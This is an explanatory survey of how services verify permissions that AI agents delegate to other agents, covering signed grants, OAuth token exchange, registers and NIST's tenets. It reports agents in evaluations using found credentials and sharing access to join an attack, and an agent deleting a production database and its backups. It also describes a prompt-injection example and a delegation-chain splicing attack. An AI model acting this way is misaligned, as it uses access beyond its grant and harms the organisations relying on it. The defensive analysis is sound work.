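# Verifying the authority of AI agents that grant permissions to other agents

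## Grants between AI agents and what has to be verified

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes an instruction, gathers information, decides on steps and carries them out through other software with little human supervision. To do this, it needs permissions, such as permission to read a database or spend money. Agents now also grant permissions, because an agent with a large task hands parts of it to other agents, which need their own access. A payment system or file store may therefore receive a request from an agent that no person directly approved, backed by a permission that another agent issued. Verifying authority means checking whether that permission is valid.

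Operating systems, banks and public authorities had rules for acting on delegated authority long before AI agents existed, and most of the available mechanisms come from them. AI agents make far more such grants, at machine speed, and nobody can fully predict what the agent issuing a grant will do next.

### How one agent hands work to another

Commonly, one agent, the orchestrator, receives a goal from a person or a program. Its language model breaks the goal into subtasks, and the orchestrator starts or calls another agent for each one, with an instruction in ordinary text. Each of these agents works in a loop in which its model picks a tool (a software interface such as "search the price list" or "submit an order"), reads the result, and picks again. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*,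 a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and note that an agent may fetch tools and resources several times. They also ask how to set "least privilege", the smallest sufficient set of permissions, for an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment.

An orchestrator's text instruction to another agent gives no access by itself. The crudest way to supply access is to copy the orchestrator's own password or key to the other agent. Services then cannot tell the two apart, and the other agent can do whatever the orchestrator can. In NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo observe that people already give agents their personal and company logins. They warn that this creates gaps in accountability, since the agent can then impersonate the person. The orchestrator can instead keep its credentials and make every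 call itself when the other agent asks. That guards against credential theft, but it creates a bottleneck, and an attacker then needs to deceive only the orchestrator.

A grant is a statement by one party that another may do certain things under stated conditions. It is usually contained in a signed data object (a credential or token) that the receiving agent shows to the service it needs.

### A purchasing example

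For example, a company might use AI agents to buy parts. Its finance service grants permissions to an orchestrator, O, and O grants narrower permissions to a sourcing agent, S.

| | Finance service to O | O to S |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | read quotes, place orders, pay | read quotes, place orders |
| Suppliers | A, B and C | A and B |
| Limit | 10,000 euros | 4,000 euros |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 15:00 |
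| Further delegations | two | one |

S is now about to bring in another agent, P, and to grant it something.

Each person, organisation, service or agent involved is a principal. The principal that makes a grant is its issuer, and the principal that receives it is its holder, so O is the holder of the finance service's grant and the issuer of the grant to S. A grant's scope is the set of actions, suppliers, amounts, times and conditions it specifies. The verifier is the service that receives P's request and must decide whether to honour it. The verifier accepts the finance service's authority without further proof, which makes the finance service the trust root. The delegation chain is the sequence of grants from the finance service through O and S to P.

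The last row of the table concerns the right to delegate, which is separate from the permission to act. Delegation is limited to two steps, from O to S and from S to P. S could let P place orders, but P could not delegate to another agent.

S may give P permission to read supplier A's quotes until 14:00, because that falls within the permissions S holds. S may not give P permission to order from C. The finance service's grant to O includes C, but O left C out of its grant to S, and S cannot bypass O to get that permission. The same applies to permission to pay.

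### Identity and authority

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation establishes what that party may do. A verifier can be certain that a request comes from P without knowing whether P may place an order. In a delegation chain the verifier has more to check, because P's permission depends on what S held, and S's on what O held. Correctly identifying all three does not establish what any of them was permitted to do.

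Booth and colleagues group their questions about identification, authentication and authorisation under separate headings. Under authorisation, they ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and whether policies can change with the agent's circumstances, such as when it gains a new tool.

Even verifying identity is harder with agents than with staff. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* covers a webinar where John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, a digital-identity association, pointed out that anyone can create an agent without a standard process for issuing its credentials. An agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and its owner can make many copies of it. Kantara's list of risks also includes "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities grow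 while its authorisation stays the same. A grant that was sensible for one version of S may therefore be reckless for a later one.

### Signatures, tokens, lists and capabilities

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. A valid signature on O's grant to S therefore shows that somebody with O's private key signed that exact text, but not that O had the authority it granted.

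Anyone who presents a bearer token gets the access it grants. NIST warned in August that bearer tokens and static API keys (fixed strings that give access to a programming interface) "do not prove identity" and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. If S leaves a bearer token in a log that P can read, P has S's permissions without any grant. A key-bound token is tied to its holder's public key, and the holder must sign each request with the matching private key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. One protocol for this is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which NIST says mitigates many kinds of token theft. DPoP gives no protection when the private key leaks too, or when an attacker persuades the rightful holder to make the request.

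Agents have already done damage with credentials they found. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity evaluations found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and passed access information to one another. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigated and counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised channel and around 700 that joined the attack. Key-bound credentials might have denied the agents one means of attack, but the agents also exploited software vulnerabilities, and no token format protects against that.

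Services also differ in where they keep permissions. With an access list, the service stores the names of those who may use each resource and checks each requester against the list. With a capability, the requester presents an unforgeable token that identifies the resource and carries permission to use it, so the service does not need to know the requester's name. An access list makes it easy to see who has access and to remove someone, but S cannot give P access until someone edits the list. Capabilities make delegation easier because S can pass one on immediately, but this also means the service may lose track of how many agents have access. The grants in the purchasing example combine features of both designs, since the agent carries them, as with a capability, and they name their holder, as an access list does.

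### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure in which every party is who it claims to be and every permission is genuine. A company ran a compiler on a shared computer. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user, who had no permission to write in that directory, gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records. It used the operators' permission to carry out the user's request because it had no way to keep the two separate. Hardy's remedy was to make users supply a capability for the output file, which both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it, instead of just a name. The user would have had no capability for the billing file,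 so the compiler could not have been directed to overwrite it.

An AI agent is a deputy that may take instructions from almost any text it reads. Suppose supplier A's quote contains the sentence "approved: pay this invoice today". S includes it in a summary for O, and O, which has permission to pay, pays the invoice, even though S never had that permission and nobody forged a credential. Security researchers call planting such text "prompt injection". Hardy's remedy only partly works here. O could require each payment request to carry its own authority, but if O's language model chooses which credential to attach to each request, injected text can influence that choice too.

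### Four questions for the verifier

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) argues that a service needs to know on whose behalf an agent acts and within what limits. It proposes extending OAuth 2.0, the common standard for giving one program limited access to an account at another without sharing the password. One token would identify the user, another would identify the agent, and a delegation token would record what the user has authorised the agent to do. The paper mainly considers a person who delegates to an agent. When the delegator is also an agent, the verifier must also check whether it had the authority it is passing on.

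1. Was the issuer entitled to grant? S needs the right to delegate, and needs it from a principal that could confer it. Had O allowed no further delegations, S could still have placed orders itself, but any grant to P would fail, however modest.
2. Is the grant within the issuer's own scope? Attenuation means making a new grant no wider than the one it derives from. A grant to P for 4,500 euros fails this test, and so does one that runs until 16:00.
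3. Is it still in force? Expiry needs only a clock. Revocation, the withdrawal of a grant before it expires, needs news. If the finance service withdraws O's grant at noon, P's token still has valid signatures and hours left to run, and the verifier has to learn of the withdrawal from somewhere outside the token.
4. Does the use match its purpose? S brings in P to buy bearings, and P orders office chairs from supplier A for 900 euros. Supplier, amount and time are all in order. A policy engine, software outside the model that applies written rules to each request, can stop the order if somebody has written the purpose down as a rule.

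Purpose is the hardest of these to check. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the face-verification company iProov, said at a conference that an agent can present a valid passkey even though nobody has verified what it specifically intends to do (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). iProov's solution is to require a live face check, which an agent cannot pass, at the moment of approval.

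That may suit a few large payments, but as a general method it would produce too many requests. Forrest himself mentioned people with more than a hundred agents working for them. NIST compares the likely result with attacks that bombard users with login prompts until they approve one. People who see too many requests click "allow" by reflex, so their approval is weak evidence of what they wanted.

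### NIST's project and its ten tenets

Companies are deploying agents before they have good ways to verify their authority. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May, an agent at PocketOS, a software supplier to automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. The chief executive said this happened because the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. The incident involved no delegation between agents, but an agent with the same permission and the right to delegate could have passed that permission to any number of others.

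NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) opened its project with the concept paper and took comments on it from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Booth and colleagues propose to apply existing identity standards to agents and to demonstrate the result with commercial products. Delegation is a separate area of interest, in which they want to link agents to specific users so that somebody remains accountable for what the agents do. The initial scope is enterprise use and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which is a large omission for delegation. The project would cover O, S and P if all three belong to the company, but it would exclude P if P belongs to an outside contractor whom the company has no reason to trust.

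The response was heavy. Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, spoke of around 650 emailed replies, most with dozens of pages attached, and said that the centre would look at consumer uses as well, as Biometric Update reports. He also remarked that standards are normally much more mature by the time NIST starts work of this kind. The centre has since released a summary of the comments, and on the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it invites feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order prescribes for federal agencies.)

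In its August post, NIST argued that early deployments repeat decades-old mistakes, such as shared logins, long-lived keys and access much wider than the task requires. It also pointed to specifications that address a newer problem. One of them, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the authorisation context along a chain of calls so that permissions narrow as agents pass them on. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which deal more with theft than with whether an issuer had the authority to grant access.

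*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE, is the fullest statement of what NIST wants. It came out on 27 October and sets out ten tenets, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. What an agent is permitted to do should stay separate from what it decides to try, and its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST writes that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and, against the confused deputy, prescribes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate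 policy and deterministic access decisions, which come out the same way every time for the same request.

A traceability record can accurately show that S launched P without showing whether S had the right to grant P any permissions.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet, and specialists disagree about whether to build on those standards or replace them. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls OAuth and its relatives "fundamentally inadequate" for systems of many short-lived, interdependent agents. NIST regards the same standards as a foundation, and Galluzzo's impression is that more specialists favour evolving them. Inside one organisation NIST's approach looks better, since the company controls both the agents and the services that check them. The objection is stronger across organisations. A commenter from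 Hushmesh, a security company that sells an alternative, explained under NIST's August post that an agent inherits the trust boundary of whoever runs it, including that operator's staff, key management and policy systems, and that everyone who relies on the agent takes on those dependencies too. A supplier that accepts an order from P is therefore trusting the company's finance service, whether or not it has examined how that service decides who may grant permissions.

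## Who may grant: trust roots, registers and the right to delegate

Before supplier A's system can accept an order from P, it must have the finance service's public key and a rule that treats grants signed with that key as valid. The delegation chain cannot provide either, because an impostor could sign an equally consistent chain with its own key. Someone at the supplier has to enter both beforehand.

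*PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008) specifies how internet software checks X.509 certificates, the signed documents with which websites prove their identity to browsers. The procedure takes the trust root (called a "trust anchor" in the paper) as an input, and the paper describes the choice of root as "a matter of policy". The root may be the authority at the top of a hierarchy, the one that issued the verifier's own certificate, or some other authority, and different applications may use different roots. Because the procedure runs the same way with any root, it produces no error message when the root is badly chosen.

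The verifier next has to connect the O named in the finance service's grant with the key that signed the grant to S. It also needs a statement that O may grant permission to place orders. Often one authority certifies that a key belongs to O while another states what O may do. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999) points out that an attacker can then obtain permissions improperly by subverting either authority. The paper's alternative, SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), attaches the permission directly to a key and leaves out the name. SPKI's trust root is an entry in the verifier's own access list, which needs no signature because it never leaves the machine and the machine's owner is assumed to have written it.

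In SPKI, names matter only for logs or for finding somebody after wrongdoing. The record that links a key to a name has to be good enough "to satisfy lawyers or private investigators", but an error in it does not give anyone access. This suits agents that exist for a few minutes, because O could create a key for S and grant it permissions without first registering a name. NIST wants every agent to be traceable to whoever launched it, so somebody would still have to keep the record, but tampering with that record would not let anyone place an order.

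### Permission to pass a permission on

In X.509, a flag called cA marks whether a certificate's holder may issue other certificates. If the flag is off or missing, the certificate still ties its holder's name to a key, but verifiers must reject any certificate signed with that key. A path-length field limits how many intermediate certificates may follow, and if the field is left out, there is no limit. The number is easy to misread because the last certificate in a chain does not count as intermediate. If the grants to O, S and P in the purchasing example were X.509 certificates, O's would need a path length of 1 to allow "two" further delegations, and S's would need a path length of 0 to allow "one".

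An issuer can also restrict the names that later certificates may contain. If O were restricted to agents.example.com, it could certify sourcing.agents.example.com but not payroll.example.com. Cooper et al. specify that the restriction applies only to the type of name it mentions, so a certificate with an email address and no domain name would pass. All these fields concern the right to certify names, and the right to certify P's name does not include the right to let P spend money.

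SPKI applies the same idea to permissions. Each certificate grants a permission and contains a delegation bit. If the bit is on, the holder may pass on all or part of that permission. Ellison et al. record the working group's debate over this design. Some members wanted no control over delegation. They argued that a holder who may not delegate can still lend out the private key, or run a service that signs whatever the intended delegate sends, so a ban achieves little and encourages bad habits with keys. Supporters of a yes-or-no bit gave the example of the US Commerce Department, which might authorise manufacturers to declare cryptographic software exportable. The department would not let them pass that authority on, because it would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer. Others wanted a number limiting how many times a permission could be passed on, to keep permissions from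 proliferating.

The original design used a number to limit the depth of delegation. It was rejected partly because nobody could predict the right depth, since a holder might need one more level just to create a temporary key for a laptop. A depth limit also doesn't restrict width, so a holder with one level left can delegate to any number of others.

Both objections are stronger for AI agents, because they decide at run time how to split a task. Designers of agent systems have nonetheless returned to numeric limits. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, recommends that an organisation set a maximum delegation depth for the agent chains it controls. Unlike a delegation bit, a depth limit prevents an endless chain of agents each starting another, but it does not prevent S from starting a thousand copies of P.

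The case for no control has also become stronger since 1999. The working group accepted the argument but assumed that people would value their private keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would make copying impossible. It also said that a lack of network connections might hinder anyone who tried to run a signing service. An AI agent is usually connected, and its job is to do things for other agents. If S had no right to delegate, P could ask S to place each order. Withholding the right still has some value, because P gets no credential to leak and every order arrives under S's name, but it doesn't stop P from influencing what S orders.

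In SPKI, anyone who can delegate a permission can also use it. The working group saw no benefit in banning delegators from using the permission, because a delegator could always create another key for itself and grant the permission to that key. Companies do want such bans, for instance to stop the person who approves payees from paying them. A ban can work if delegators may grant permissions only to holders that somebody else has registered, because a delegator could not then invent a recipient.

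SQL, the standard language for databases, also has a yes-or-no setting. A user who receives a privilege "with grant option" may grant it to others. OAuth's token-exchange extension, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), instead defines an optional field, may_act, that names a party allowed to act for the token's subject. If S's token names P in this field and P presents it to an authorisation server to request a new token, the server can check that P is the party named.

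The field only identifies P. An expiry time has no meaning inside it, and it has no place for a narrower scope or a count of further delegations. If S wanted to let P only read quotes, and only until 14:00, the server's own policy would have to set those limits. The delegate must also be known when the token is issued, which is awkward for an orchestrator that creates agents as it goes. The new token can list earlier actors in nested fields, but the standard treats them as information only.

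### What "speaks for" lets a verifier infer

*Authentication in Distributed Systems*, by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, describes the reasoning behind such checks in a general form. It defines a relation called "speaks for" between principals, which may be named parties or communication channels. If A speaks for B, a verifier may treat any statement by A as if B had made it. A cryptographic key counts as a channel, so a certificate for S amounts to a claim that a certain key speaks for S. The relation is transitive, so if the key speaks for S and S speaks for O, the key speaks for O.

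A verifier must check who created each link. If O states that S speaks for O, the verifier may believe it, because O is giving away only its own authority. If S states that P speaks for O, the verifier may believe it only if S already speaks for O. For example, if S states that P speaks for the finance service, the verifier should reject the statement unless a series of links leads from S to the finance service.

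In its plain form, the relation grants too much authority for the purchasing example. If S speaks for O without restriction, S can pay invoices as O and can also make P speak for O, even if O didn't mean to let S delegate. The theory addresses this with compound principals, which can express an adopted role or a delegated authority. The supplier's access rule could name "S on behalf of O" and allow that combination to place orders but not to pay.

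The Coalition for Secure AI similarly recommends that agents' tokens identify both the agent and the party it acts for. It also distinguishes the permissions an agent has in its own right from those it exercises for somebody else. A verifier cannot tell these apart if the token names only one party.

### How agents get identities now

All of this assumes that a verifier can tell O from an impostor. It often can inside a company's own cloud systems. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, gives each program an X.509 certificate or a signed token. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) reports that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production, and concedes that SPIFFE offers stronger guarantees than the paper's own protocol for stable programs in a managed cluster.

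Prakash argues that SPIFFE is poorly suited to agents because it needs dedicated servers and takes too long to issue certificates for short-lived agents. The Coalition for Secure AI disagrees, and lists SPIFFE identities among its preferred options for dynamic or higher-risk agents. Prakash is promoting a competing design, so his objection deserves some caution. It matters most for small organisations without these servers. For a company that already runs them, adding agents looks easier than adopting a new protocol.

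Authority is harder to verify between companies. A2A (Agent-to-Agent), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different suppliers find one another through "agent cards". Prakash notes that agents declare their own identities in these cards and that nothing independent confirms them. An agent could therefore claim to be the purchasing agent of a well-known manufacturer without the manufacturer's knowledge. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that A2A does have standard ways to authenticate the endpoint an agent runs on. These can establish that a message came from a particular web address, but a company selling to the agent would still have to know that the address belongs to the manufacturer and that the manufacturer has authorized the agent to buy on its behalf.

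Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) replaces the self-description with a signed identity document. The document contains the agent's public keys, an expiry date and delegation settings, which in his example include a maximum depth of three. A long-lived agent gets an identifier based on its organisation's domain name, and the verifier fetches the document from that domain. A short-lived agent's identifier is the public key itself, so the verifier does not need to fetch a document.

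The agent signs the document with its own key. Prakash writes that this exposes tampering even if an attacker takes over the domain, but that is true only for a verifier that already knows the key. An attacker who controls the domain could publish a new document signed with a new key, and a first-time verifier could not detect the change. Because the agent signs the document itself, the maximum depth can limit what the agent does but cannot give it a right to delegate. That right has to come from whoever starts the chain, in the signed token that AIP uses for the grant.

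According to Zhou and Zhang, another design, SAGA, separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of the requests that follow. In the purchasing example, S might be free to open a conversation with a contractor's agent, but that agent would still need separate authority for anything it asked S to do. The distinction is useful because it is easy to confuse being able to reach an agent with being able to trust it.

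Many services may not check identity. Prakash's paper opens with a scan of about 2,000 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic through which agents call tools and data sources. None had authentication. Such a server cannot enforce any rule about who may grant permissions, because it cannot identify the requester.

Prakash takes the figure from a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic, but does not describe how Knostic chose the servers. A scan of servers reachable over the internet would miss those inside company networks, which may be better or worse protected. MCP now has an optional authorisation layer based on OAuth 2.1, and a count from 2025 cannot show how many operators have switched it on since. The scan is good evidence that people put MCP servers online without protection, but it gives little support to the claim that no server today has any.

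### Looking authority up in a register

A verifier can look up an agent's authority instead of reading it from a credential the agent carries. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines et al., 2026) describes one such system, the Authority Protocol, which is aimed mainly at payments. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the protocol, and the paper presents a design but reports no tests.

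The central component is a versioned record in which an organisation states who may act, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long. It also states when more than one person must approve. An agent has no authority of its own under this scheme. A person with authority under the record can grant some of it to a registered agent, and the system stores the grant along with who made it, which version of the record allowed it, and whether the agent may delegate further. The system adds later changes as new entries, so an auditor can reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do on any past date.

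Their worked example shows how the right to delegate a permission can be narrower than the permission itself. Jane, a finance director, may approve vendor payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000. The record also lets her delegate to a procurement agent, but only for payments to approved cloud-service vendors, up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month, and the agent may not delegate further. A yes-or-no bit, as in SPKI, could not express these limits, because anyone who may delegate a permission may delegate all of it.

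When the agent proposes to pay a $3,800 invoice, the system checks Jane's authority in the current version of the record and compares the payment with the limits of her grant. If both checks pass, it sets aside $3,800 of the monthly allowance and issues a credential that works once, for that exact payment. The stored grant is evidence of what Jane allowed, and presenting it does not release money.

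A $50,000 invoice from a new vendor goes to Jane and a second approver. Their approval covers only that payment and does not change the agent's limits. The approvers also need their own authority for the payment, so the agent cannot get around its limits by asking a colleague who lacks that authority.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, also store delegations centrally, but as links in a graph. Each stored fact is a triple of an object, a relation and a subject, for example (supplier A's order form, may submit, S). To decide whether a principal *u* has relation *ℓ* to an object *o*, the system computes

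Check(*u*, *ℓ*, *o*) = (*u* ∈ Users(*o*, *ℓ*)),

where Users(*o*, *ℓ*) is the set of principals that it can reach by following the stored links and the rules for combining them. When S delegates to P, the system adds a link through which P can reach the order form. The link may carry a condition, such as an expiry time or a requirement that P run inside the company network, and the system tests the condition at each check. If it fails, the system treats the link as absent.

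Ibrahim and Li prefer this to tokens because a token's contents stay fixed once it is issued. Their design also adds delegation on top of a company's existing access rules, so the company doesn't have to rewrite them for agents. They support the design with formal proofs and with speed tests on large synthetic models, which address whether the system applies its entries correctly and quickly. Somebody still has to make sure that the entries are right.

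### Credentials and registers compared

A verifier can check a self-contained credential without contacting another service. Supplier A needs the finance service's public key and a clock, and the finance service can be offline when P's order arrives. A register must be available at the time of the order, unless the verifier relies on a recent signed copy of its status. Blackburn and colleagues accept a copy for low-risk payments but require a live response for a new payee or an irreversible transfer. If the system cannot get a recent enough response, it holds, reviews or refuses the payment. An outage could therefore halt a company's purchasing, including routine orders.

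In return, a register can keep a running total of spending. Without one, S in the purchasing example could spend its 4,000 euros at supplier A and again at supplier B, because neither supplier sees the other's orders. Blackburn and colleagues describe two $4,000 proposals that arrive together when $5,000 of the month's allowance remains. The register handles them one at a time, so only the first gets its money. A signed token cannot keep this total because it does not change when somebody else spends.

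Signed credentials and registers also differ in where mistakes happen. Any issuer in a chain of signed credentials can make one. For example, a language model that misjudges what P needs may sign an unwise grant, which then circulates until it expires. A wrong entry in a register misleads every verifier that consults it, but it can be corrected in one place.

A register also needs rules about who may edit it. Ellison et al. give the example of a firewall in front of a US military network. A list of everyone allowed through would be huge, and it would need a second list of who may change it, because nobody in the Army should decide on access for the Navy. They expected that second list to need lists of its own, until the whole set mirrored the structure of the Defense Department. With delegated certificates, the firewall needs only one entry, which gives a key belonging to the Secretary of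 Defense the right to delegate all access. Storing a huge list is no longer much of an obstacle, but controlling who may edit it is still a problem. If O can write to the register, its right to grant covers exactly what it is permitted to enter there, so the company has to set that permission as carefully as the terms of a signed grant.

Within one company, a register seems the better place to record who may grant permissions. These rights change less often than individual grants, the company can correct them centrally, and it controls the services that look them up. O could still issue short-lived signed grants to S and P. The verifier could then consult the register only about O's right to issue them, or only for expensive orders.

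Supplier A probably cannot read the company's register, and the company would rather not reveal everyone's spending limits. The Coalition for Secure AI describes two ways to deal with outside agents. The supplier can register each one in advance and assign it an identity and keys, which gives strong guarantees but takes effort for every new customer. Or it can check signed, time-limited claims with each request, using keys that the other organisation publishes. For unknown agents, the Coalition advises cautious defaults such as read-only access.

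Checking claims scales better and is probably the only practical choice for open markets. But the supplier still has to trust the other organisation's claim that the signer was entitled to make the grant. Prakash makes a related complaint that OAuth requires two organisations to formally link their authorisation servers before either can verify the other's tokens.

ChainIT proposes to act as the go-between. The company would give the supplier a portable extract from its authority record that reveals only the relevant permission, and the supplier would check it against ChainIT's keys and status service. The supplier would then not need to keep a key for every agent it deals with. This also makes ChainIT a trust root for every supplier that takes part, and Blackburn and colleagues list a compromise of ChainIT's signing systems among the risks their design does not remove.

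## Checking a chain of grants

Suppose supplier A has entered the finance service's public key in its order system as a trust root. At 11:00, S sends the system an order for bearings worth 1,200 euros. S attaches two signed grants, one from the finance service to O and one from O to S, and signs the order with its own private key. The system has never dealt with O or S, and it must decide whether to accept the order using only the two grants, the signed order, its own settings and a clock.

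### From the finance service to S

The system starts at the trust root and works towards S.

1. **Signature on the grant to O.** The system checks this with the finance service's key from its own settings, never with a key that arrived with the order.
2. **Match between holder and next issuer.** The finance service's grant contains O's public key. The system uses that key, and no other, to check the signature on the grant to S. If some other agent had signed the grant to S, this check would fail, even if that agent had a perfectly good key of its own.
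3. **Right to delegate.** The finance service allowed O two further delegations. O could therefore issue a grant to S and allow S at most one more, which is what it did.
4. **Validity times.** Both grants have to be in force at 11:00. If O had written 20:00 into S's grant, a system that looked only at the last grant would accept orders for two hours after O's own authority ended at 18:00.
5. **Intended recipient.** The grant to S covers suppliers A and B, and the order itself has to name A. Otherwise A could forward the order and both grants to B, and B would see a valid order that S never sent it.
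6. **Possession of the key.** The grant to S contains S's public key, and the system uses it to check the signature on the order. The signature has to cover the order's contents and a number that S has not used before, so that nobody can alter the order or submit it twice.

The same procedure works for a chain of any length. Call the grants *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, and let *k*₀ be the trust root's key, *kᵢ* the holder's key in grant *gᵢ*, and *dᵢ* the number of further delegations that *gᵢ* allows. The verifier requires that

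- *kᵢ*₋₁ verifies the signature on *gᵢ*, for every *i* from 1 to *n*;
- 0 ≤ *dᵢ* ≤ *dᵢ*₋₁ − 1, for every *i* from 2 to *n*;
- the current time lies within the validity period of every *gᵢ*;
- *kₙ* verifies the signature on the request, and the request names this verifier.

In the example, *d*₁ is 2 and *d*₂ is 1. A grant from S to P would have to set *d*₃ to 0. On the same pass, the verifier checks whether each grant's scope lies within the scope of the grant above it and whether anyone has withdrawn a grant.

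Each grant contains the key that must sign the next one, so nobody can combine grants from different chains. Suppose the company has a second orchestrator that is allowed to order from supplier C, and S puts that orchestrator's grant in front of its own grant from O. Both grants are genuine, but the second orchestrator's key did not sign S's grant, so the chain fails at step 2.

Many companies use OAuth instead of sending suppliers a chain like this. An authorisation server reads the existing tokens and issues a new one. The supplier sees only the new token, so it depends on the server to have checked that the old tokens belonged together.

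### How OAuth token exchange works

*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines the standard way to exchange one token for another. The request must include a subject token, which identifies the party on whose behalf somebody will act. It may also include an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. The requester can specify the service where it wants to use the new token and the scope it wants.

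To bring in S this way, O would send its own token to the company's authorisation server as the subject token, along with S's credential as the actor token. The server validates both, applies the company's policy and signs a new token, possibly with a narrower scope. The supplier then has only one signature to check and needs only the server's key to check it.

The new token can represent either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it names only the finance service, so the supplier cannot tell that an agent is involved. With delegation, it names the finance service as the subject and S as the current actor, in a field called "act". An "act" field can contain another, so S's entry can include O as the previous actor. Jones and colleagues leave it to the server and its policy whether to issue a token that names both parties.

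An exchange also doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one. Extending O's token doesn't change when S's token expires. A server may pass on the revocation of O's token, but the protocol doesn't require it to.

The standard allows recipients to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors, listed further inside the token, are "informational only". Supplier A may therefore accept the order because S is acting for the finance service, but not because O's name also appears.

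The most likely reason is that the recipient has little evidence about earlier actors. The server's signature covers the whole token, so nobody can alter the list afterwards, but O has not signed anything to confirm that it chose S. Two servers may also build the list by different rules, because Jones and colleagues place no requirements on how the parties come to trust one another. An agent that exchanges its token twice may appear in the list twice, so a recipient that counts entries would mistake one agent for two.

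### Delegation chain splicing

In February 2026, a message to the IETF's OAuth working group described a way to obtain a signed record of a delegation that never took place. The attached write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, points out that the server validates the subject token and the actor token separately. The standard does not require it to check that they belong to the same task.

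In one of the write-up's hypothetical examples, Dr Patel, a hospital oncologist, uses a clinical-notes agent that delegates to a lab-results agent. Dr Kim, a radiologist at the same hospital, uses an imaging agent that delegates to a report generator. An attacker who controls the clinical-notes agent sends the server Patel's token as the subject token and the report generator's credential as the actor token. Both are genuine, so the server signs a token that identifies the report generator as acting for Patel through the clinical-notes agent. The report generator, which was only meant to work with radiology images, could then use the token to access oncology records.

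The attacker might find the report generator's credential in a log or on shared infrastructure. The signed record is then false, because the report generator took no part. Or the attacker might control both agents and have the report generator log in normally and hand over its credential. The record then correctly shows which agents were involved, but the clinical-notes agent had no right to bring in the report generator. A fix that stops one of these attacks may not stop the other.

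Ignoring earlier actors would not help in the hospital example, even if they are informational only, as a defender of the standard could argue. The report generator is the current actor, and the standard tells recipients to rely on that entry. According to the write-up, earlier actors will also matter in practice, because anything in a log will end up in an audit and companies already write access rules around questions such as how many agents separate a request from a person.

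The server in this attack is honest and follows the standard, and only one agent has to be compromised. In the write-up, this is the answer to the objection that OAuth already assumes a trustworthy server. When a chain crosses several organisations, no single server sees all of it, so a server may accurately copy a false history that another server signed.

How much the attacker gains depends on the services involved. The clinical-notes agent already holds Patel's token and can read whatever that token allows. Splicing helps if some service gives the report generator more access than the clinical-notes agent, or if the attacker wants the log to attribute the attacker's actions to another agent. If the server ties the new token to the report generator's key, an attacker with only a stolen credential cannot use the token.

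The write-up rates the weakness as critical for systems that use the chain for access decisions, policy or audits. It argues from the text of the standard, with the AI models Claude and Gemini as reviewers, and reports no attack on a working server. Jones and colleagues allow a server to refuse tokens that its policy does not accept, and they note that authenticating the requester lets the server check who may receive a delegation. A server can therefore prevent splicing today, but the standard does not require the check.

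### A related flaw in Microsoft Entra ID

The write-up cites CVE-2025-55241 as a real-world precedent. This was a vulnerability in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organisations. Microsoft's official record, *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), confirms the vulnerability, classifies it as improper authentication and gives it the maximum severity score of 10, but contains no technical explanation.

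Dirk-jan Mollema, who found the vulnerability, writes in his blog post *One Token to rule them all* that it combined undocumented "Actor tokens", which Microsoft's services used among themselves to impersonate users, with a validation flaw in an older programming interface. He says it could have given him full access to every organisation's Entra ID, except probably those in national clouds. The splicing write-up attributes the flaw to a service that accepted actor tokens without checking which organisation they came from.

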